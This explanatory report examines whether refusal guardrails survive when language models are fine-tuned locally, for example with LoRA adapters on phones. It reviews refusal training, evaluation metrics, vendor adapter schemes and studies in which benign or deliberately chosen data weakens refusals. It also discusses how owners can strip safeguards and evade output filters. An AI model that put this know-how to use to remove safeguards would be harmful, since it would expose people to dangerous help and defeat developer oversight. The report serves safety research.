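# Can safety guardrails survive in locally personalized AI models that developers cannot inspect?

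## What are safety guardrails, and what does local personalization change?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. A guardrail is any mechanism meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. Local personalization means adapting a model to one user on hardware, or with data, that the developer (the company that built the model) cannot inspect. For example, a phone might train its assistant overnight on the owner's messages so that the assistant's drafts sound more like the owner. The developer tested its guardrails on the model it shipped, but the owner now uses a slightly different model that the developer cannot access.

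### How a model learns to refuse

The first and longest phase of training uses a very large body of text to teach a model to continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Developers then train the model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this in two stages.

In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate good examples. To make each one, OpenAI takes a request on a sensitive subject, attaches the written safety rules for that subject, and tells a reasoning model to consult them before it answers. Another model, which also has the rules, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers, but with the rules deleted from the requests. The model being trained has to learn to apply the rules without seeing them, which builds them into its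 weights.

In the reinforcement stage the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. OpenAI's older method based the reward on whether the model had correctly refused. Yuan and colleagues replaced this with a product:

r = h × s

Here s is the safety of the answer and h is its helpfulness, each between 0 and 1. An answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative might have s = 1 and h = 0.5, for a reward of 0.5. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5, which can therefore respond to an ambiguous request with general guidance that leaves out the operational detail. Older models either answered such requests fully or refused outright.

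Refusal behavior is the guardrail that lies in the model's weights. It is a trained tendency to decline harmful requests, not a rule that the computer executes. The same weights also encode the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, and refusal behavior is not a separate component that developers could lock.

Other guardrails sit around the model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call these system-level defences, as opposed to model-level defences, which alter the model itself. The most common is a filter that checks the user's request before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. Often the filter is a guard model, a separate classifier with its own weights, so retraining the main model doesn't change it. But a filter only helps if somebody runs it, and users can sometimes get past it. Mazeika and colleagues cite earlier work showing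 that a model that has lost its refusals can help a user evade an output filter, for example by writing the answer in code.

Because each kind of guardrail can fail, developers combine them. The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls this "defence-in-depth", with safeguards during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. A developer that runs the model on its own servers controls all of these. A model on a private laptop may have only the safeguards from training, unless somebody ships a filter with it and the owner leaves it on.

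### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specific set of example inputs and the outputs the model should produce for them. At each step, the training software changes the weights slightly to make the example outputs more probable. The standard training objective has no separate term for preserving refusal behavior as the weights change.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a new model as large as the old one, so it is impractical on a phone. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which takes less memory and is now a standard way to adapt a model. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called the LoRA adapter.

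Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person training the adapter chooses the rank r, which is much smaller than d or k. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning would train all 16,777,216 of its entries. With a rank of 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, so the adapter for this matrix has 131,072 trainable entries, or 0.78% of the number in W₀.

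The saving grows with the size of the model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using a rank of 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. A hundred personal versions sharing one frozen model would need about 354 gigabytes, compared with about 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

A small adapter can still have a large effect. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so it can shift all 16.8 million entries at once, although its low rank limits how many independent patterns those shifts can follow. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as the rank rises.

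Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapted model initially matches the shipped one exactly, and any loss of refusals comes from the training that follows. Anyone who has the original weights can remove the adapter and restore the shipped model, including its refusals. But the device can also store only the sum of W₀ and BA, which leaves a single altered model with no separate adapter.

### Measuring whether a model still refuses

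To find out whether fine-tuning has weakened refusals, researchers put the same harmful requests to the model before and after. A collection of such requests is a harmful-request benchmark. HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviors, from cybercrime to harassment, and *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing:

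ASR = (1/N) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ)

N is the number of requests, Pᵢ is the i-th request and Rᵢ is the model's response to it. The judge, J, returns 1 if the response counts as harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. If a model complies with 30 of 200 requests, its attack success rate is 15%. The word "attack" comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals. In fine-tuning research, the "attack" may be just a harmful request in plain words, with no trick.

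People are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of responses, so J is nearly always a program. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the main kinds. Early studies used string matching, which counts a response as a success for the attacker if it does not open with a stock refusal phrase. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it also counts rambling and useless responses as successes. Later judges are classifiers trained on labelled examples, or general language models that follow written instructions. Some of these use a rubric to score qualities such as how specific and convincing the response is. The best of the six judges that Mu compared splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with human labels 92% of the time in one dataset and 95% in another.

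An error rate of a few percent sounds harmless, but it matters when the changes under study are themselves a few percentage points. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then the rate a study should expect to report is:

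expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two models each comply with half of the harmful requests they receive, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported compliance rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks clearly safer, although the two are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues make this argument about jailbreaks, but it also seems to apply to a model before and after fine-tuning. Personalization changes how a model writes, which may change the judge's error rates.

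They raise two other problems that bear on personalization. The first is the number of attempts. A request that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so single-attempt and repeated-attempt success rates measure different things. The owner of a local model can ask as often as they like without anyone tracking the number of attempts. The second is the content of the benchmarks. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a harmless question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

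A model can also give a harmless answer without refusing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses one judge to assess whether the model complied and another to assess whether the text is harmful. The distinction matters more now that developers train models to give safe partial answers, which a compliance judge may count as failures.

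### What a developer can normally inspect

When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can check both the training data and the resulting model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and withholds the model if too many of the answers are harmful. The checks are automatic, so employees don't have to read anyone's files, and the service keeps only the verdict. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes a similar test of the finished model in 13 safety categories, each with a pass mark. However, OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model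 lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

Local personalization takes away most of these checks. The table gives the extreme case, in which nothing leaves the device.

| What there is to check | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Local personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can scan it | It stays with the user |
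| Training method and settings | The developer controls or records them | The developer may supply them but cannot see whether the device used them |
| Adapted weights | The developer holds them | They exist only on the device |
| Answers to a benchmark | The developer can test before release | Only the device can run the test |
| Answers in daily use | The developer can monitor them | The developer does not see them |
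| Power to stop a bad model | The developer can withhold it | The model is already in the user's hands |

The developer still knows the model it shipped, so it can fine-tune copies on its own data and test how well the refusals survive. But these tests only cover the kinds of data the developer thought to include. Asking users to send in their adapters would create a privacy risk, because an adapter is trained on private data and may reveal some of it.

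### Three cases

Who adapts the model, and why, matters as much as the technique. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) distinguishes benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content and is not meant to weaken safety, from adversarial fine-tuning. Local personalization also requires distinguishing adversaries who control only a small part of the training from those who control all of it.

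A well-meaning user wants a more useful assistant and doesn't object to the guardrails, so if refusals weaken, it is by accident. Such a user will normally accept the device's default training method and filter, so a developer can protect them by choosing good defaults. Scanning the training data for harmful content does little in this case because the data contains none.

In federated learning, many devices jointly train one shared model without handing over their data. A poisoning participant sends in updates designed to damage that model, which puts the other users at risk. This participant controls one device, or perhaps several, but not the server that combines the updates. A safer training program on each device wouldn't stop the participant, who can choose not to run it. Having the server limit the influence of any single device might work.

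An owner who wants to remove the safeguards has the whole model and can try as many times as they like. They can delete the filter, ignore the recommended training method and fine-tune on harmful examples, so any defence that relies on their cooperation fails. The remaining options are tamper resistance, meaning safeguards in the weights that withstand later changes, or controls that the owner does not hold, such as restrictions set by the company that provides the operating system or service on which the model runs.

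So a result about one case is weak evidence about the others. A filter that a determined owner can delete in a minute may still protect millions of people who would never think of deleting it. Strong tamper resistance could hinder ordinary users if weights that resist harmful training also resist useful training. A developer that sees neither the data nor the adapted weights often cannot tell which kind of user it is dealing with, so it has to choose its defences without knowing.

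## Who personalizes models on devices today, and what can the developer see?

As of late 2026, hardly any product trains a language model on a person's private data on that person's device. Apple, Microsoft and Google all supply small language models that run locally, and all three have used LoRA adapters with them. But each adapter serves an app or a feature and is the same for all of its users. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) says that the models on today's phones ship "with identical weights to every user". Any personalization comes from text that the phone adds to the prompt, such as a few of the owner's past messages.

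A shared adapter can still weaken refusals, but somebody can test it once for all its users. If every phone trained its own adapter, each phone's model would need its own test.

### One adapter for all of an app's users

For its 2025 operating systems (version 26), Apple let app developers train adapters for its on-device model. Apple's toolkit guide, *Foundation Models adapter training*, specifies a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a GPU. The developer supplies 100 to 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses for a basic task, and 5,000 or more for a complex one. The finished adapter is about 160 MB, and users' devices download it from a server. In *Training Custom Adapters*, a developer describes training one in about 69 minutes on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, less than Apple specifies.

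Apple left adapter testing to the app developer. Its guide explains how to measure an adapter's quality and has one sentence on safety: "Be sure to also evaluate your adapter for AI safety." It doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score. Developers needed Apple's permission to distribute an adapter, though not to train one, and the guide doesn't mention a safety review as part of that request.

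Apple has since ended the scheme. In June 2026 a developer asked in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* for a version that would work with the next operating systems. The reply, which gave no reason, was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* for the same month describes another way to customize, in which an app can supply its own on-device model and run it through Apple's programming framework. Under OS 27, the system model therefore keeps the weights that Apple tested, and an app that needs custom weights has to use another model, whose refusals may be stronger or weaker than those of Apple's model. Apple also states that it does not train its own models on users' private data or interactions.

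Microsoft still offers adapters for Phi Silica, the small model built into some Windows PCs. Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* tells app developers to collect at least a few thousand sample conversations and submit them for training on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Training typically takes 45 to 60 minutes. The developer then downloads the adapter and ships it with the app, which runs it locally.

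The training job runs on Microsoft's computers, but Microsoft states that the training data is not available to it. So the location of the training does not by itself determine what the model's developer can see. The Phi Silica guide does not describe the data scan or the safety test that Microsoft runs when customers fine-tune larger models in its cloud.

It does list four risks of fine-tuning:

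- Poor or harmful training data can lead to inaccurate or harmful answers.
- Narrow data can cost the model some of its general knowledge.
- The model may repeat private passages from the training data.
- Its outputs may become harder to explain.

The list does not include loss of refusals. The first item comes closest, but it concerns harmful content in the data, so an app developer with clean data would have no reason to expect a problem. The second item is more cautious than Microsoft was at the May 2025 launch. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft's Pavan Davuluri said this kind of training can improve a specific task without affecting the model's broader capabilities.

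In its platform card for Phi Silica, which describes the model's uses and limits, Microsoft says it has not published evaluation metrics. It asks companies that deploy the model to test it on the kinds of prompts their users will send and to monitor it afterwards. A content filter screens prompts and answers, and app developers can adjust it within limits.

Only Google trains adapters for Gemini Nano, the model built into recent Android phones. *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) describes how Google adapts the model to features such as summarizing and proofreading. Google prepares a test set for each supported language and scores the model's answers using other language models, statistical measures and human raters. If the scores fall short, Google trains an adapter for that feature and ships it with the model.

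Google's documentation for app developers, *Gemini Nano*, describes an Android system service called AICore that contains the model, its adapters and its safety filters. The documentation lists no way for an app to supply its own adapter. AICore keeps no record of requests or answers after processing them. Google can therefore inspect an adapter fully before release, but it does not see how the adapted model answers people afterwards.

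An Android app developer who wants custom weights can supply a separate model. In a 2026 talk on the AI Engineer site, Google staff pointed such developers to LiteRT-LM, software for running a model inside an app. The developer blog johnoreilly.dev describes an app that takes this approach to analyze golf swings, using a small Gemma 4 model that the app's makers fine-tuned to imitate Google's larger Gemini. Gemma is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, so Google plays no part in training or testing the app's version.

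### Models that people train on their own data

Second Me, an open-source prototype from the company Mindverse, comes close to the fully private case. Mindverse's *Second Me* describes software that the user installs on a personal computer and that trains a personal model on documents the user gives it. Most of the starting models come from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 series. A Windows or Linux computer with 16 GB of memory can handle a model of up to about 2 billion weights, and one with 32 GB can handle about 3.5 billion.

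*AI-native Memory 2.0* (2025), the paper on the system, describes the training pipeline as fully automated, so nobody has to look at the training examples or test the resulting model. The owner can also connect the model to a network and let other people and apps query it, in which case weakened refusals would affect those people too.

People with some technical interest can also fine-tune an open-weight model without a packaged product like this. Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning tool, is available as a desktop app, a web interface and code, and it can train on Macs. *Unsloth Studio*, a guide from the GPU rental company Vast.ai, lists the minimum GPU memory for LoRA training with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits each: 3.5 GB for a model with 3 billion weights, 6 GB for 8 billion, 8.5 GB for 14 billion and 41 GB for 70 billion. A high-end gaming card has 24 GB. The 70-billion-weight model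 is too large for gaming cards, but NVIDIA markets a small desktop machine, the DGX Spark, for local fine-tuning.

Hobbyists who want a model that writes in their style use the same software as owners who want to remove the safeguards, and the company that released the weights sees none of this work.

Some consumer apps also learn on the device, but they provide little evidence about refusals. Draw Things, which generates images rather than text, trains LoRA adapters on the user's own iPhone, iPad or Mac, for example to teach the model a new face from three or four photos. The FUTO Keyboard for Android includes a small language model that predicts the next word. According to FUTO's manual, the keyboard learns new words as the owner types and stores them in a personal dictionary. The manual doesn't mention changes to the model's weights, though FUTO's code repository includes a fine-tuning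 screen and lists on-device fine-tuning as an eventual goal, with a question mark. Even if the model were fine-tuned, it only suggests words, so it has little refusal behavior to lose. Google's Gboard keyboard instead trains shared models across many phones.

The table compares the main designs. "Model's developer" means the company that built the original model and trained it to refuse certain requests. Often a different company adapts the model.

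| Design | Who trains, and where | Whose data | Who tests the result | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple adapters (ended with OS 27) | App developer, on a Mac or Linux machine | App developer's | App developer | Apple's guide describes no inspection of the data or the adapter |
| Phi Silica adapters | App developer, in an Azure job | App developer's | App developer | Not the training data |
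| Gemini Nano adapters | Google, before release | Google's choice | Google | Everything except daily use |
| Open-weight model inside an app | App developer, on any suitable machine | App developer's | App developer | Nothing after the download |
| Second Me | User, on a personal computer | User's documents | Nobody, unless the user does | Nothing after the download |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned at home | Owner, on a personal computer | Owner's choice | Nobody, unless the owner does | Nothing after the download |

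In the first three rows, an accountable company has both the data and the adapter, and could run a refusal benchmark before release. For Apple's and Microsoft's adapters, though, that company did not build the guardrails and may not know how to test them.

### What training on a phone requires

Geyko and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion weights, on an iPhone 17 Pro. They describe their runs as the first complete training runs of a multi-billion-weight language model on a phone.

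Memory is the first obstacle. Full fine-tuning stores three extra numbers for every weight: a gradient, which indicates how to change the weight, and two running values that the training algorithm uses to set the size of the change. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, a model with 3 billion weights would need

3 billion × 4 numbers × 2 bytes = 24 GB

before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB, and iOS shuts down any app that uses more than about 6.

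Three techniques bring the total under that limit. LoRA removes nearly all of the extra numbers, because only the small adapter needs them. Quantization stores each frozen weight in about 4 bits, which cuts the model to roughly a quarter of its size. Each training step runs an example forward through the model, then works backward to calculate the gradients using intermediate results from the forward pass. With gradient checkpointing, the phone keeps only some of these results and recalculates the others when it needs them.

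Without checkpointing, iOS stopped the training once examples reached 512 tokens (the word pieces a model reads), and 89% of the records in the test histories were longer than that. With checkpointing, the phone could train on examples of 1,024 tokens, using at most 4.1 GB of memory. A model with 8 billion weights was still impractical because it could train on at most 256 tokens at a time, enough for only 0.3% of the records.

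The second obstacle is time. Geyko and colleagues found that the duration of a run depends almost entirely on the number of tokens:

t ≈ 0.0112 × T + 13

Here t is the time in seconds and T is the number of training tokens, counting every pass over the data. For a person with 1,000 emails of 200 tokens each, three passes make 600,000 tokens, so training would take about 1 hour and 52 minutes. At the measured 0.04 joules per token, it would use about 43% of a full battery charge.

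In measured runs, training on a history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours on battery power and used 47% of a charge. Training on 987 reviews took more than seven hours with the phone plugged in, and on battery the phone shut down a little over halfway through. But many people would have much less data. For 100 users with shorter histories, a median of 36 records each, training took a median of three minutes.

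Long runs are slow partly because the phone heats up. Its speed fell by about half, mostly within minutes, and pausing to let it cool did not save time overall. The software also slowed the runs. Apple's MLX, the framework that Geyko and colleagues used, had a fast routine for the backward pass, but the routine was faulty and no code called it. Repairing it made a complete run 1.47 times as fast, and MLX now includes the repair. Nine of the ten other frameworks they examined had no such routine.

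On the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues tested, iOS let the app use the GPU only while the app was open and the screen was on, so an outside company could not easily offer overnight training. Android has looser rules on background work. Apple sets the rules for iOS, so it could presumably schedule such training for its own assistant.

Other groups have also trained models on ordinary phones, though feasibility still depends heavily on the phone and the software. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models in *MobileFineTuner*. The cryptocurrency company Tether released open-source software for training models that store each weight in under two bits. According to Tether's *LoRA Fine-Tuning BitNet b1.58 LLMs on Heterogeneous Edge GPUs via QVAC Fabric* (2026), training a 1-billion-weight model on about 300 short medical questions took 1 hour and 18 minutes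 on a Samsung Galaxy S25 and 1 hour and 45 minutes on an iPhone 16. The iPhone could also train a 13-billion-weight model. On a Google Pixel 9, a single pass with a 2.7-billion-weight model took 304 minutes in one storage format and 1,570 minutes in another. Geyko and colleagues trained a slightly larger model on a phone in under two hours, making three passes over more and longer records.

It is less clear whether the result is worth the effort. Geyko and colleagues tested their adapters on LaMP, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts a particular user's choices and writing. When the task was to tag movies as the user would, personal adapters trained on the phone raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6%, close to the result on a server. Most of the gain came from the user's own data. In the server version, an adapter trained on somebody else's history added only 1.2 points, compared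 with 12.7 for one trained on the user's own. But on news categories and headlines, the two other tasks with many test questions per user, the gain was under one point. Even in movie tagging, people with fewer than 100 records gained only 0 to 4 points on average. The eight people with more records gained 17, but their phones also have to train the longest.

These tests did not cover refusals. In the first of the recipe's two stages, a server trains an adapter on many people's data to teach the model the task, then merges the adapter into the model's weights. In the second, the phone trains a personal adapter on top. A developer could run a refusal benchmark after the first stage but could not see any of the second.

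### Generating a personal adapter without training

Some Google researchers doubt that phones should do this training at all. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, call it "computationally prohibitive" on a mobile device. They seem to have a different standard in mind from Geyko and colleagues, whose paper a month later appears to contradict theirs. Augenstein and colleagues are concerned with products, where the built-in model is about as large as the phone can run and the phone must also run other software. The weights of one such model take up 3.2 GB even at 4 bits each, on high-end phones with 12 to 16 GB of memory in total. Geyko and colleagues chose a model that would fit and let training occupy the phone for hours.

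Augenstein and colleagues propose a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. It works in three phases:

1. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, away from users' phones, on data from many people. For each person, the hypernetwork reads some examples of their writing and produces a LoRA adapter. The training software attaches that adapter to the language model, measures how well it predicts other text by the same person, and adjusts the hypernetwork to do better.
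2. Each phone downloads the finished hypernetwork and runs it on its owner's examples. It first condenses them into a list of numbers that represents the owner's style, then converts that list into the matrices A and B of a personal adapter. This needs only forward passes, like ordinary use of the model, so the phone avoids the costly backward pass.
3. The phone attaches the adapter whenever the owner uses the model.

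The developer still would not see the owner's data or the adapter. But the developer would have built the only program that produces adapters, so it could test more than it can with ordinary local training. Before release, it could feed the hypernetwork writing samples from thousands of test users, attach each resulting adapter to the model and send the model harmful requests. A narrow layer in the hypernetwork also limits the range of adapters it can produce. That range could still include adapters that weaken refusals, and the tests could miss them if an owner's writing was unlike any of the samples.

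## Does personalizing on harmless data weaken refusals?

Training on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. The reported losses range from slight to nearly total, though a few models refused harmful requests more often after training. Most of the evidence comes from public datasets rather than private messages, so it applies only indirectly to local personalization.

### The first measurements

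In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested two models that were current at the time. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and updated all 7 billion weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions paired with helpful answers. They also connected Llama 2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about pictures. Each run passed over the data once, and the Llama 2 runs used the official recommended settings.

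They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Later researchers call this benchmark HEx-PHI. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly and from 0% to 18.8% after LLaVA-Instruct. Its increase after Alpaca was from 1 fully harmful answer to about 53, out of 330 requests.

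After training on harmless data, the models still refused most harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues trained on 100 openly harmful examples instead, the rate of harmful responses rose to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama 2. With every harmless dataset, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds, so an average can hide a large loss in one area.

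### Later studies

In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight chat models on technical questions about mobile networks, which seem about as harmless as training data can be. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. The three telecom datasets had 600,000, 8,000 and 80 examples, and they kept a fifth of each for testing. They measured safety with two general benchmarks, HEx-PHI and DirectHarm, and with 125 harmful telecom requests of their own, such as how to destroy a base station.

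All nine combinations of model and dataset did worse on all three benchmarks. After training on the largest dataset, the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm rose from 11.3% to 27% for Llama 3.1 and from 18.2% to 34.5% for Qwen 2. For Llama 2, it rose to 36.7% from either 5% or 2% (two tables in the paper give different starting figures).

The smallest dataset, with 80 examples, did about as much damage as the middle one, with 8,000. Llama 3.1 reached 17.5% with 80 examples and 18.2% with 8,000, while Qwen 2 reached 26.6% and 26.3%. Given the batch size and number of passes, training on the 80 examples would have updated the weights only about ten times. This matters for phones because a user may have little data. The median user in one of Geyko and colleagues' phone experiments had 36 records.

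Djuhera and colleagues also tested two published telecom models, which gave unsafe answers to between 73% and 88.5% of the general harmful requests. These results are weaker evidence about personalization because the models may never have learned to refuse. Their makers continued the first phase of training on telecom text, then taught the models to chat using data with no examples of refusing. Such training usually starts from a model that has not yet learned to refuse.

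*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also reports higher attack success rates for Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on math problems, short texts labelled by sentiment, and code.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, checked how repeatable such results are. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal amounts of Alpaca and Dolly. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details of training. After each of five passes over the data, they tested the model on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench.

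Every combination complied with substantially more harmful requests than the original model, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes over Dolly, one copy of the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. Researchers who train each model only once could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of a different dataset or a successful defence.

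Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from training itself or from the content of the training data. They had the Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers. Its refusals weakened only slightly, and after one pass over the Dolly questions they had improved. In this test, LoRA and quantization did little harm by themselves, and most of the loss came from training on text the model would not have written.

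GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer harmful requests after Fraser and colleagues trained it through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI applied extra safeguards during or after training. Partway through the tests, OpenAI also flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because SORRY-Bench includes requests for it. They had to drop ten questions as a result.

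### The challenge from Canada's National Research Council

Three of that study's four researchers also worked on a 2026 study that casts doubt on much of this literature. In it, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the National Research Council, objected that earlier work had chosen its training settings almost arbitrarily. If nobody checks whether the trained model is good at its task, a loss of safety may come from a training run that no sensible developer would use.

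They therefore chose mostly tasks with checkable answers: school math problems (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no reading questions. The fifth dataset was Alpaca. They trained two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion. For each model and dataset, they used four LoRA settings and saved a version after each of five passes over the data, for 400 versions in all. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks and used the guard model Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers as harmful or not.

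Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered, while accuracy on the task kept rising. The last version was usually the most accurate, so a developer would probably choose it. By that point, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before training. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the version best at the math problems, unsafe answers had risen from 5.1% to 6.9% for the larger Llama and from 6.8% to 7% for the larger Qwen. Unsafe answers from the smaller Qwen, which had started with poor refusals, fell from 27% to 8.5%.

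*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports "substantial safety degradation" after LoRA training on the same math dataset, including for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The two studies used different training settings and safety tests, so the dataset alone evidently does not determine the outcome.

Some of the worst results in the Canadian study were errors in judging the answers. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, which judged the answers, labelled many of these unsafe, and the reported rate of unsafe answers for the larger Qwen rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. But a single letter doesn't help someone make a weapon. These answers show that the model had lost its ability to hold a conversation, not that it had become less safe.

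Even when the models gave coherent answers, the choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion. After math training, the larger Llama was safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench requests but less safe on a set of clearly harmful requests from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

These findings rule out the claim that harmless fine-tuning always weakens refusals. They also make a high attack success rate hard to trust unless somebody has checked that the answers make sense, especially after training on one-word answers. But they do not discredit the results of Qi and colleagues, because Alpaca's answers are ordinary text, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider incoherence unlikely after training on it.

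The recovery may also depend on how one defines safety. With the smallest Llama model and Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer harmful answers as training went on, but the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures only whether the model complied, recorded more compliance overall. Fraser and colleagues used the same SORRY-Bench judge, and the compliance rate in their study either rose or stayed high through all five passes. So the two Canadian studies conflict less than they appear to. A small model may become more willing to comply while its answers remain too poor to be harmful.

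The recovery also may not carry over to a phone. The smallest model in the study, closest in size to what a cheap phone can run, ended up less safe on all four checkable tasks, with its rate of unsafe answers rising from 9.4% to between 10.7% and 17.1%. Training on a phone uses battery and time, which encourages stopping after a pass or two, when the larger models were often at their least safe. Choosing settings by task accuracy also requires a task with right answers, and there is no obvious accuracy score for sounding like the owner in an email to a friend.

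Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the loss of safety often comes from poor training choices rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and learning a new task. They cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, without making the model less useful, by adjusting the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and the number of updates. They identified unsafe answers by keyword matching, which is crude, but the size of the drop suggests that careful default settings could protect many well-meaning users.

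### Why the results range so widely

The widest range of results comes from a single study of models that accept speech. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained Kimi-Audio on harmless spoken questions. They tested it on a spoken version of AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests. Before training, the attack success rate was 4.6%. Training on a random half of the questions lowered it to 2.9%, while training on a random three quarters raised it to 32.7%. Training on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests raised it to 87.1%.

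The table shows how much the results differ across studies. The rates are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks and judges differ.

| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 80 telecom questions | 11.3% | 17.5% |
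| Djuhera and colleagues | Qwen-2-7B | 600,000 telecom questions | 18.2% | 34.5% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Math problems | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen-3-4B | Math problems | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Roh and colleagues | Kimi-Audio | Random half of the spoken questions | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Roh and colleagues | Kimi-Audio | Quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests | 4.6% | 87.1% |

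An ordinary user would not select harmless data for its resemblance to harmful requests, but some people's files may resemble them anyway because their work or interests are close to dangerous subjects. An owner who wants to remove the safeguards could also choose such data deliberately, and a scan for harmful content would not flag it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) goes further and constructs harmless training examples from questions that the model wrongly refuses.

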